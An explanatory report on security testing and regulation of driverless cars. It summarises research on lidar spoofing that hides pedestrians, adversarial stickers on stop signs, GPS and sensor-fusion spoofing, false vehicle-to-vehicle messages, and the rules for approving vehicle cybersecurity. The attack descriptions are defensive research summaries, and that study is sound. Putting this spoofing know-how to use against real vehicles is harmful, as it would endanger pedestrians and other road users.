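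Newer lidars can recognise their own pulses by the interval between them. Manufacturers added this feature so that several lidars could work close together without interfering, and like Alice's checksum, it is weaker against deliberate attacks. Sato and colleagues got past it with an improved attack, which hid the pedestrian every time at 60 km/h until the car was 40 metres away. Between 30 and 20 metres, the success rate fell to 50%. But at that range, the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the attack is hard to tell apart from the software's ordinary failures.

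No self-driving software was controlling the fast car, so these results don't show that a driverless taxi would hit someone at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues also tested a small vehicle driven by Autoware, the open-source system, at lower speeds. It stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when attacked. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The researchers did not test commercial driverless taxis, which may have their own defences. They warned the companies before publishing.

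### Altered signs on production cars

Attacks that work in a laboratory can fail on cars sold to the public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models that display the signs they recognise. They drove each car across the roof of a parking structure towards stop signs or 25 mph signs bearing stickers made by three published methods. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, three times each.

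Only two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.7%, whereas the original studies reported an average of 51.6% for stickers tried on software they had not been designed for. But those two worked in all three attempts, and both hid stop signs from the same model of car. Although the low average is reassuring about cars in general, it understates the risk to anyone who owns that model. Some of the 28 combinations that failed might also work if tried again, because a sticker that works 60% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing three times in a row (0.4³ = 0.064).

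One reason for the low figure may be memory. Three of the four models remembered a sign for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only after driving past the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time, independently at each:

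0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%

A fake sign needs to work only once. If the car accepts it 10% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 moments is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone who tested only the recognition software would have ranked these two attacks in the wrong order.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model that the stickers fooled did store signs in memory, and no sticker worked on the only model that didn't. All four cars were ordinary cars with driver assistance, whereas a driverless taxi may also have stop signs marked on its map.

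### Do more sensors solve the problem?

A car that compares several sensors is harder to fool unless an attacker can fool them together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), researchers put matching false objects in the camera and lidar data given to perception software, and the software accepted 342 of 400 as real (85.5%). The experiment did not test whether a car would then brake.

Attackers can also target the car's estimate of its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that lidar spoofing on real vehicles shifted this estimate by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. GPS can be spoofed too, and *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes attacks made of many small steps as much harder to detect than one big jump. At 5 centimetres a second, a false position would drift 4 metres in 80 seconds.

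*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the lidar's estimate with readings from the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning from inside the car and can't be changed by a roadside laser. The paper reports that this method detected lidar spoofing accurately and reduced the error in position. A test of sensor fusion should therefore include an attacker who fools two sensors at once, and at least one sensor that the attacker can't reach.

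### STPA-Sec: one analysis for faults and attacks

Most of the tests in the table check either safety or security. STPA-Sec, which extends Leveson's hazard analysis to cover attacks, can produce one test plan for both.

The analyst draws the car, the company's staff and its servers as a set of controllers, showing what commands each one gives and what information it receives in return. The analyst then takes one command at a time and asks how it could be dangerous. For a driverless taxi waiting behind a school bus, the command might be "drive on":

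- The car receives it when it shouldn't, while children are still boarding.
- The car doesn't receive it when it should, and blocks the road after the bus has gone.
- It comes at the wrong moment, such as a second before the stop arm folds in.
- It lasts for the wrong length of time, so the car stops again halfway past the bus or keeps going when a child runs out.

Next, the analyst looks for causes. The car might receive "drive on" too early because its software misreads the lights, a remote agent makes a mistake, the agent's picture is ten seconds old, or someone forges the answer or replaces the picture. Each cause suggests a test. Simulation can check the software, fault injection can delay the picture, and backend testers can try to forge the answer or swap the image. The threat analysis of the forged answer in the previous section didn't consider that the picture might be old. An STPA-Sec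 analyst would be more likely to notice this, because the method covers the information going to the agent as well as the commands coming back.

The amount of analysis grows quickly. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied the original, safety-only version of STPA to a fully automated vehicle project at Continental, a car-parts supplier, and found 176 hazards and 129 unsafe scenarios. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a single hazard led to 103 scenarios. The researchers linked 55 of these to conditions that could cause trouble without a fault, and discarded variants outside their scope. That is sensible for one study, but a company that does the same needs to make sure another team analyzes the discarded variants, or both teams could miss an attack.

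*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites a comparison on over-the-air updates in which STPA-Sec identified more hazards than another method, CHASSIS. It also warns that STPA-Sec can overlook security problems unrelated to safety, such as leaked data. STPA-Sec lists possible causes but doesn't show whether they are present in the finished car, so somebody still has to run the tests.

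### Attack injection

In attack injection, researchers put false data into a running simulation and measure the effect on traffic. They judge an attack by the harm it does to road users rather than by whether it fooled a piece of software.

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on cars that broadcast their position and speed to one another. They simulated 1,870 vehicles over an hour, with 374 as attackers and 150 others able to react to the messages they received. They wrote 76 attacks, sorted them into nine groups, and ran the same traffic 11 times: once without attacks, once for each group, and once with all nine groups together.

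| Run | Collisions | Collisions in which a car was acting on a false message | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66 | 0 | 794 |
| False speed and motion | 105 | 17 | Not stated |
| Flooding with messages | 65 | 0 | Not stated |
| False vehicle dimensions | 66 | 0 | 861 |
| All nine groups together | 66 | 7 | 859 |

False vehicle dimensions left the number of collisions unchanged but raised near-misses (two vehicles coming within 1.5 seconds of colliding) by 8%, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed the effect. Flooding involved the most attacker messages, about 235,000, but caused no extra collisions.

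The worst group included a stationary car that reported a speed of 46 metres per second, or 103 mph. The car behind it accelerated and hit it two seconds later at about 15 mph. A keyed code would not have prevented this, because the false speed came from a genuine member of the network. False information can also spread through cars that report accurately. In one case, a car moved off because of a false message and then correctly reported that it was moving, which caused a second car to move off. A filter for false messages would not have blocked the report to the second car, because that report was true.

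Most of the differences in collision counts could be due to chance. Four of the nine groups had fewer collisions than the run without attacks, and false messages are unlikely to make traffic safer. If collisions occur independently, two runs that each have an expected count of 66 will typically differ by about √(66 + 66) ≈ 11 by chance. Only the increase from 66 to 105 clearly stands out. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario and fixed random seeds, so they could not measure this variation. Each run took three to four hours, so repeating all 11 with 30 different seeds would take about seven weeks on one computer, or less than two days on 30.

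The simulation also made the cars easy to fool. While a car was acting on a message, the researchers switched off the simulator's check that the car was keeping a safe speed behind the one in front. A real driverless car would probably see the stationary car with its own sensors. The results are better for comparing attacks and tracing their effects than for predicting how many crashes would happen on a real road.

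*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a simulation in which the target car combined its own lidar with data shared by other cars. False shared data made it brake needlessly on 9 of 12 roads, cutting its speed by about half within a second. In another test, the false data showed a stopped vehicle outside the car's lane when it was actually in the lane, and the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. The researchers' defence detected the attack in all 22 runs, including the ones where the car drove normally and a team watching only for crashes would have missed it.

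### Does the minimal-risk stop still work?

A driverless car's last defence is to stop by itself, so testers should check whether it can still do so when an attacker controls part of it. Published work on these stops mostly concerns ordinary failures. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, analysed publicly documented incidents and found that stopped cars had obstructed traffic and interfered with emergency services. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings isn't making a minimal-risk manoeuvre, although it may end up somewhere safe by luck.

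That matters for a compromised car, because analysing the surroundings takes sensors. If a laser hides a parked van, the car may drive into the van as it pulls over. Braking in its lane would avoid the van but might leave the car in front of a truck. A company could test this on a closed track by giving testers control of one part at a time:

1. With the telematics unit under their control, testers send false commands to cancel the stop. The car should stop anyway.
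2. With the lidar disabled or showing false objects, the car should slow down, use its other sensors, and avoid a dummy vehicle at the kerb.
3. With one of two braking channels sending false messages, the other should still stop the car within a set distance.
4. After each stop, testers check whether the company's staff received a warning and could move the car.

The last step matters because a safe stop may become unsafe. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that traffic can change around a car on the shoulder, and recommends ending such a stop as quickly as possible. The car that stopped for a false wall would fail this step if its software still detected the wall and nobody could correct the error.

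Testers need many runs of each, and even hundreds of clean runs would cover only the parts that they chose to compromise.

### Why results expire

A test result applies only to the version tested, and a security patch creates a new version. Suppose engineers add keyed codes and counters to the brake messages so that nobody can forge or replay them. If the brake control unit restarts on the road and loses count, it may reject genuine commands as old ones, so the patch would have created a new way for the brakes to fail. Repeating the penetration test would probably not reveal this, but fault injection would if an engineer restarted the unit while the car was moving.

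Testing takes time, though, and the hole stays open until the patch is installed. The choice depends mainly on whether attackers know about the flaw. Here is an example with invented numbers. Safety tests of a patch take 14 days. An attack would cause 55 serious crashes, and an untested patch has a 1 in 50 chance of containing a fault that causes ten:

| | Daily chance of attack | Expected crashes from waiting 14 days | Expected crashes from patching untested |
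|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw is secret | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 × 55 ≈ 0.08 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |
| Flaw is public | 1 in 100 | 0.13 × 55 ≈ 7 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |

The company should test a patch before releasing it while the flaw is secret, but release it immediately once the flaw becomes public. Often it can instead make the attack harder without changing the driving software, as Sprint did for the Jeep. A driverless taxi company could also switch off the affected feature or keep its cars in the depot while it tests.

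How quickly a flaw can be fixed also depends on where it is. The two carmakers could repair their login servers within about two hours partly because they didn't have to change how the cars drive. A patch to a brake controller needs far more checking. Engineers can save time by keeping security functions separate from driving functions, because they can then show which safety tests a patch can't affect.

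A company also needs to test a new software version for the problem it was meant to fix. Waymo's school-bus repair shows that installing new software doesn't prove the cars now behave correctly.

A test result can become outdated even when nothing in the car changes. The older lidar attack removed at most about 20% of the measurements from two models that recognise their own pulses, so a tester could fairly have reported that both resisted it. The improved attack by Sato and colleagues, used on the same two models, removed 96% from one and 100% from the other.

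### What a pass allows a manufacturer to claim

The claims below are the most that a pass would support.

| Test | What the manufacturer can claim after a pass |
|---|---|
| Road miles | "On these roads, over this many miles, our cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers." |
| Scenario simulation | "This software handled these situations, as our simulator models them." |
| Fault injection | "The car responded safely to each of the faults we caused." |
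| Hazard analysis | "We have a safeguard for every hazard we identified from faults and errors." |
| Threat analysis | "We have reduced or accepted the risk from every attack we identified, on these assumptions." |
| Penetration test of the car | "These testers, with this much time and access, did not gain control of this version of the car." |
| Penetration test of the backend | "These testers, on the same terms, could not send commands to cars or read riders' data through our servers." |
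| Fleet-level exercise | "In this rehearsal, our staff regained control of this many cars within this many minutes." |

The claims for hazard analysis and threat analysis describe the engineers' reasoning, so they need support from tests of the actual car. For sensor spoofing, a manufacturer has to combine several tests. Penetration testers can measure which false signals get into the sensors, simulation can show how the car responds to them in thousands of situations, and track tests can check a sample of those results on a real car. Together, these tests could show that the cars responded safely to the spoofing attacks the manufacturer tried, but not that they would respond safely to every possible attack.

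## What do the rules require manufacturers to test?

In Europe, Britain and China, an authority must approve a new model's safety and security before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify the safety of their own cars, and the federal advice on hacking is voluntary. None of these systems clearly requires an outsider to try to break into the manufacturer's servers, where studies find the largest share of reported flaws.

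Type approval is permission to sell a model after an authority has checked it. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its cars meet the standards, and the government can test them once they are on sale.

| | Must safety be shown before sale? | Must security? | Does anyone outside the company try to break in? | Are the backend and remote assistance covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
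| European Union | Yes, to an authority | Yes | An authority tests a sample of the car's defences | The backend in documents; remote staff may not drive |
| Britain | Yes, to an authority | Yes, for new models since June 2026 | As in the EU | The backend in documents; a new law will license operators |
| China | Yes, to an authority | Yes, for new models since January 2026 | Laboratories run set tests on the car | The car's link to the servers, but not the servers themselves |
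| US federal law | No, the manufacturer certifies it | No | No, but federal guidance recommends it | Only in guidance |
| California | Yes, before driverless service | The company must follow the federal guidance | No specific requirement | Partly, through permit conditions |

### Regulation 155 checks the company, then the car

The European and British security rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes regulations that countries can adopt. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) applies to any car, truck or trailer with at least one control unit, whether or not it drives itself. It has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The process has four steps:

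1. The manufacturer applies for a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the way it organises its work against attacks. It must show how it rates risks, tests its cars, watches for attacks and manages its suppliers. The certificate lasts for up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.
2. The manufacturer applies for approval of a particular model. It submits a risk assessment, a description of the car's defences and the results of its own tests. The assessment must consider a list of more than 60 examples of attacks and weaknesses.
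3. The authority, or a testing organisation that it appoints, checks the documents. It then tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has really built in the defences it described. It tests only a sample, concentrating on the highest risks, and may do this together with the manufacturer.
4. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

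A sample can easily miss a broken defence. Suppose that a manufacturer describes 60 defences, three of which don't work, and the authority picks 12 at random to test. The chance that it picks none of the three is:

48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58 ≈ 0.51, or about 51%

Concentrating on the highest risks improves these odds for the most important defences, if the manufacturer rated the risks sensibly. But if the manufacturer overlooked an attack, there may be no defence against it to test. An authority could hire penetration testers to look for such attacks, but the regulation doesn't mention penetration tests.

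The list of attacks is good. It includes unprotected gateways that let someone send messages on the CAN bus, passwords left over from development, dishonest staff, and intruders who reach the backend over the internet. A manufacturer that used this list in 2015 would have had to consider the route used to hack the Jeep.

The risk assessment therefore considers the backend, but the authority's own tests are of "a vehicle of the vehicle type". If a carmaker's login servers still accepted a default password, as two companies' servers did in 2026, an inspector who tested only the car would see it correctly obey commands from the real backend and would have no reason to fail it.

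Countries also disagree about who should do the checking. Britain has proposed that an authority should refuse to approve a model if a different authority certified the company's management system. Manufacturers' associations reply that companies would then need several certificates for the same system. They would rather let the approving authority demand more information about the system and refuse approval if it doesn't get enough. A UN task force discussed the question in September 2026 without reaching agreement, according to papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The manufacturers' proposal could work if authorities use these powers, but a company could still choose a lenient authority to certify it.

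The manufacturer's duties are supposed to continue until the last car of a model is no longer in use. In May 2026, however, a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs raised questions about the legal basis for duties after production ends and about which authority they concern. A car can easily stay in use for ten years after production ends, and most of the attacks it faces in its last year may not exist when it leaves the factory.

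### Regulation 156 covers updates

UN Regulation 156 uses the same two stages for software updates. An authority first certifies the company's update process and then approves the model. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, and can do so with signatures like the one in the toy example with the secret 7. If an update fails halfway, the car must return to its earlier software or enter a safe state.

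Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to work out whether it affects anything an authority has approved. A new map colour would not, but a patch that changes how the brakes respond might. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. This protects drivers from careless patches, but it can also delay urgent ones.

An identification number links the software in a car to its approval. In November 2026, Japan proposed clarifying that anyone with a standard reader should be able to read this number from the car's diagnostic port. An inspector could then quickly check whether a car has the approved version. This check would catch a missed update more reliably than an attack, because someone who replaced the software might leave the number unchanged.

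### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. A manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also let auditors examine how it manages safety, and keep monitoring the cars after sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain among the supporters.

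The rules come in two versions. The first is a "global technical regulation" that countries can write into their own law. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products, explains that this version works with either self-certification or type approval. The second, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but calls them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

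The new rules leave most of the detail on cybersecurity to Regulations 155 and 156. They also cover remote assistance only briefly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to "remote" functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, switching off the automated driving system from a distance. The proposal it summarises would have UNECE define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version.

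Britain has pointed out a related gap in Regulation 155. Manufacturers must manage risks from their suppliers, but a company that runs driverless taxis may be the manufacturer's customer. If that company supervises its cars from its own control room, someone who breaks into the control room could send the cars requests that look genuine. Regulation 155 doesn't define how anyone should manage that risk.

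In GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), Britain proposes that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what level of protection their workstations need. The task force decided in July that the proposal needed more work and did not get to it in September. The proposal would be an improvement, but instructing operators is a weaker safeguard than checking that they have complied.

### Europe, Britain and China

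Since 2022, the EU has had its own type approval for driverless systems in cars and trucks that stay within a set area, travel between fixed points, or park themselves. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle. When the car is standing still, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre it proposes. After a minimal-risk stop, the operator may also ask the car to move itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h (about 4 mph). Tesla's practice of letting staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph would not fit this definition of a remote operator.

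Manufacturers can register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves. For these cars, it lists eight places where testers may have to put an obstacle, such as behind a curve on a ramp. In its general requirements, only one sentence covers information that the car receives from outside, such as data from sensors in the garage. That sentence requires the manufacturer to ensure that the information is available, compatible and secure.

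EU approval lets a company sell a vehicle, but each country can still decide where and how it may operate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both approval and operation. A car will need authorisation as self-driving and must be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company that runs cars with nobody in charge on board will need an operator's licence. The government planned to start pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and bring in the whole system in the second half of 2027. A regulator could close the gap that Britain found in Regulation 155 by making control room security a condition of the licence.

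China's standard GB 44495-2024 is mandatory for new models from January 2026 and for existing ones from January 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a security management system, but it also sets specific technical requirements and tests for them. For example, a tester can alter a remote command and check that the car rejects it. A car also fails if the manufacturer has not dealt with a serious flaw in it that appeared in a recognised vulnerability database more than six months earlier. This rule targets old, unrepaired flaws like those found in the Chinese contests.

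Fixed tests make results easier to compare than under Regulation 155, where each authority decides how to test. But manufacturers know the tests in advance and can prepare for them, while attackers can try other methods. The tests also cover only the car, so they would miss a flaw in the login servers.

### The United States

American carmakers have certified their own vehicles since the 1960s. NHTSA writes the safety standards, buys some cars to test, and can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. *Computers on Wheels* (Blumenthal and Csernatoni, 2022) contrasts this with the closer oversight of type approval in Europe and Asia. Self-certification lets companies introduce new technology faster, but the public may be the first to encounter a problem.

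NHTSA's main advice on hacking is *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), which is voluntary. It recommends penetration tests by qualified people who did not help develop the product. The American advice is more demanding on this point than Regulation 155, which is binding but doesn't specify how independent the manufacturer's own testers should be.

The recall of 1.4 million vehicles after the Jeep hack showed that recall powers can cover a security flaw even if nobody was hurt. NHTSA also investigated whether the supplier of the Jeep's entertainment system had sold similar equipment to other carmakers. But a recall starts only after somebody has found the flaw, and the agency can use one only if the flaw threatens safety, so it would be hard to apply to a backend that leaks every customer's location.

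Congress has considered requiring more. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017, would have required a written cybersecurity plan for every automated car, but the Senate did not pass it. A 2026 House bill with the same name would require a safety case and let each company exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from certain safety standards, instead of the current 2,500. How much the bill would improve security depends on whether the safety case had to cover attacks. Federal officials have no routine way to learn how remote assistance works, so Senator Markey had to ask the companies by letter before the Senate hearing.

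States decide which driverless cars may operate on their roads. In California, a driverless taxi company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and another from the Public Utilities Commission. Hong reports that companies must show they can monitor, update and maintain their fleets while following the federal cybersecurity guidance. California therefore requires companies to follow guidance that is voluntary at the federal level. However, much of that guidance is worded only as what companies "should" do, so a company can follow it in many ways.

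The Public Utilities Commission also reviews a passenger safety plan. When Waymo wanted to add San Diego, Sacramento and a new vehicle, it got the DMV's approval in November 2025 and sent the commission a new plan in January. The plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) has seven parts, including rider education, rider support and responding to adverse events, but none is specifically about cybersecurity. It describes a team that runs exercises to prepare for events affecting the fleet. These exercises could include a cyberattack, but the company's summary of the plan doesn't mention one.

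Another federal rule, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025, restricts where a car's technology can come from. Starting with the 2027 model year, companies may not sell passenger cars in the United States with certain Chinese- or Russian-linked software for connectivity or automated driving. Limits on connectivity hardware start with the 2030 model year. The rule addresses threats that testers might miss, such as a supplier's government ordering it to send a harmful update years after the sale. But it doesn't require manufacturers to test how well a car resists attack, so an American telematics unit with no password would comply.

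### May outsiders look for flaws?

American copyright law generally prohibits breaking digital locks on software, even in a car you own. Since 2016, an exemption has allowed this for good-faith security research on vehicles. The researcher must have acquired the vehicle lawfully or have the owner's permission, and must use the results mainly to improve safety or security. The exemption lasts three years at a time, and the Librarian of Congress last renewed it in 2024.

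The exemption applies only to copyright law. Someone who enters a company's servers without permission may still break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith, but companies can still sue them.

American law therefore gives the clearest protection to someone who buys a car and takes it apart, as Miller and Valasek did before the exemption existed. It gives less to someone who tests the servers that cars connect to, and does little for research on driverless taxis, which outsiders can't buy. A state could change this by making independent tests of retired cars and copied servers a condition of companies' permits.

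China's 2021 rules require a manufacturer to report a flaw to the government within two days of learning about it, and researchers generally may not publish the flaw before a fix is available. The limit on publication gives the manufacturer time to repair the flaw, but it also stops researchers from threatening to publish, which can push a slow company to act. The reporting requirement gives officials a list of flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

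### Does the law repeat the split?

The law mostly treats safety and security separately, and security has its own regulation, certificate and tests. In the EU's driverless rules, "functional safety" concerns malfunctions and "operational safety" concerns things like fog, missed detections and foreseeable mistakes by other people, but neither definition mentions attackers.

There are good reasons to approve cybersecurity separately from safety. An expert on braking distances may know nothing about login servers. Regulation 155 requires authorities to have staff with cybersecurity skills, which would be harder to guarantee if security were one part of a long safety review. A separate regulation can also cover the millions of connected cars that still have drivers. A crash test remains valid while the car's structure stays the same, but a new hacking tool can make last month's security test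 obsolete. With separate approvals, an authority can demand new security tests without repeating the crash tests.

The argument for joining the safety and security assessments is that separate ones can miss some dangers. For example, someone might break into a taxi operator's control room and tell a car that a stopped school bus is not a school bus. The new UN rules on automated driving do not define remote assistance and rely on Regulation 155 for security, but Regulation 155 does not say how to manage risks from operators. Each authority could therefore do its job properly without anyone testing for this attack.

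A sticker on a stop sign poses a similar problem. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and the sticker doesn't touch any part of the car. The regulation does list interference with sensors as a threat, but it suggests securing systems with remote access, which would not help a camera read the sign. A safety assessor might call the sticker an attack and leave it to the security team. The JRC discusses natural failures and attacks separately in its work on AI in cars, but concludes that vehicle testing must adapt to both. Louay Abdelkader of QNX told Hong that policymakers separate safety and security too often.

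A single approval covering both safety and security could delay urgent patches, and safety engineers might treat hacking as an afterthought. It would be better to keep separate experts and tests but require a single argument that connects their results. For example, if the safety case depends on two braking channels failing independently, the manufacturer would have to cite a security test of that assumption. If it depends on remote agents giving honest answers, someone would have to test what happens when an intruder answers instead.

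Authorities already have some of what they need to check safety and cybersecurity together. A footnote in Regulation 155 lists the two main safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, alongside the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of what its security assessors should know. The new UN rules on automated driving already require manufacturers to present evidence that the whole system is safe. A regulator could ask for the missing links between the safety and cybersecurity evidence without merging the approvals, as long as one named authority was responsible for checking them.
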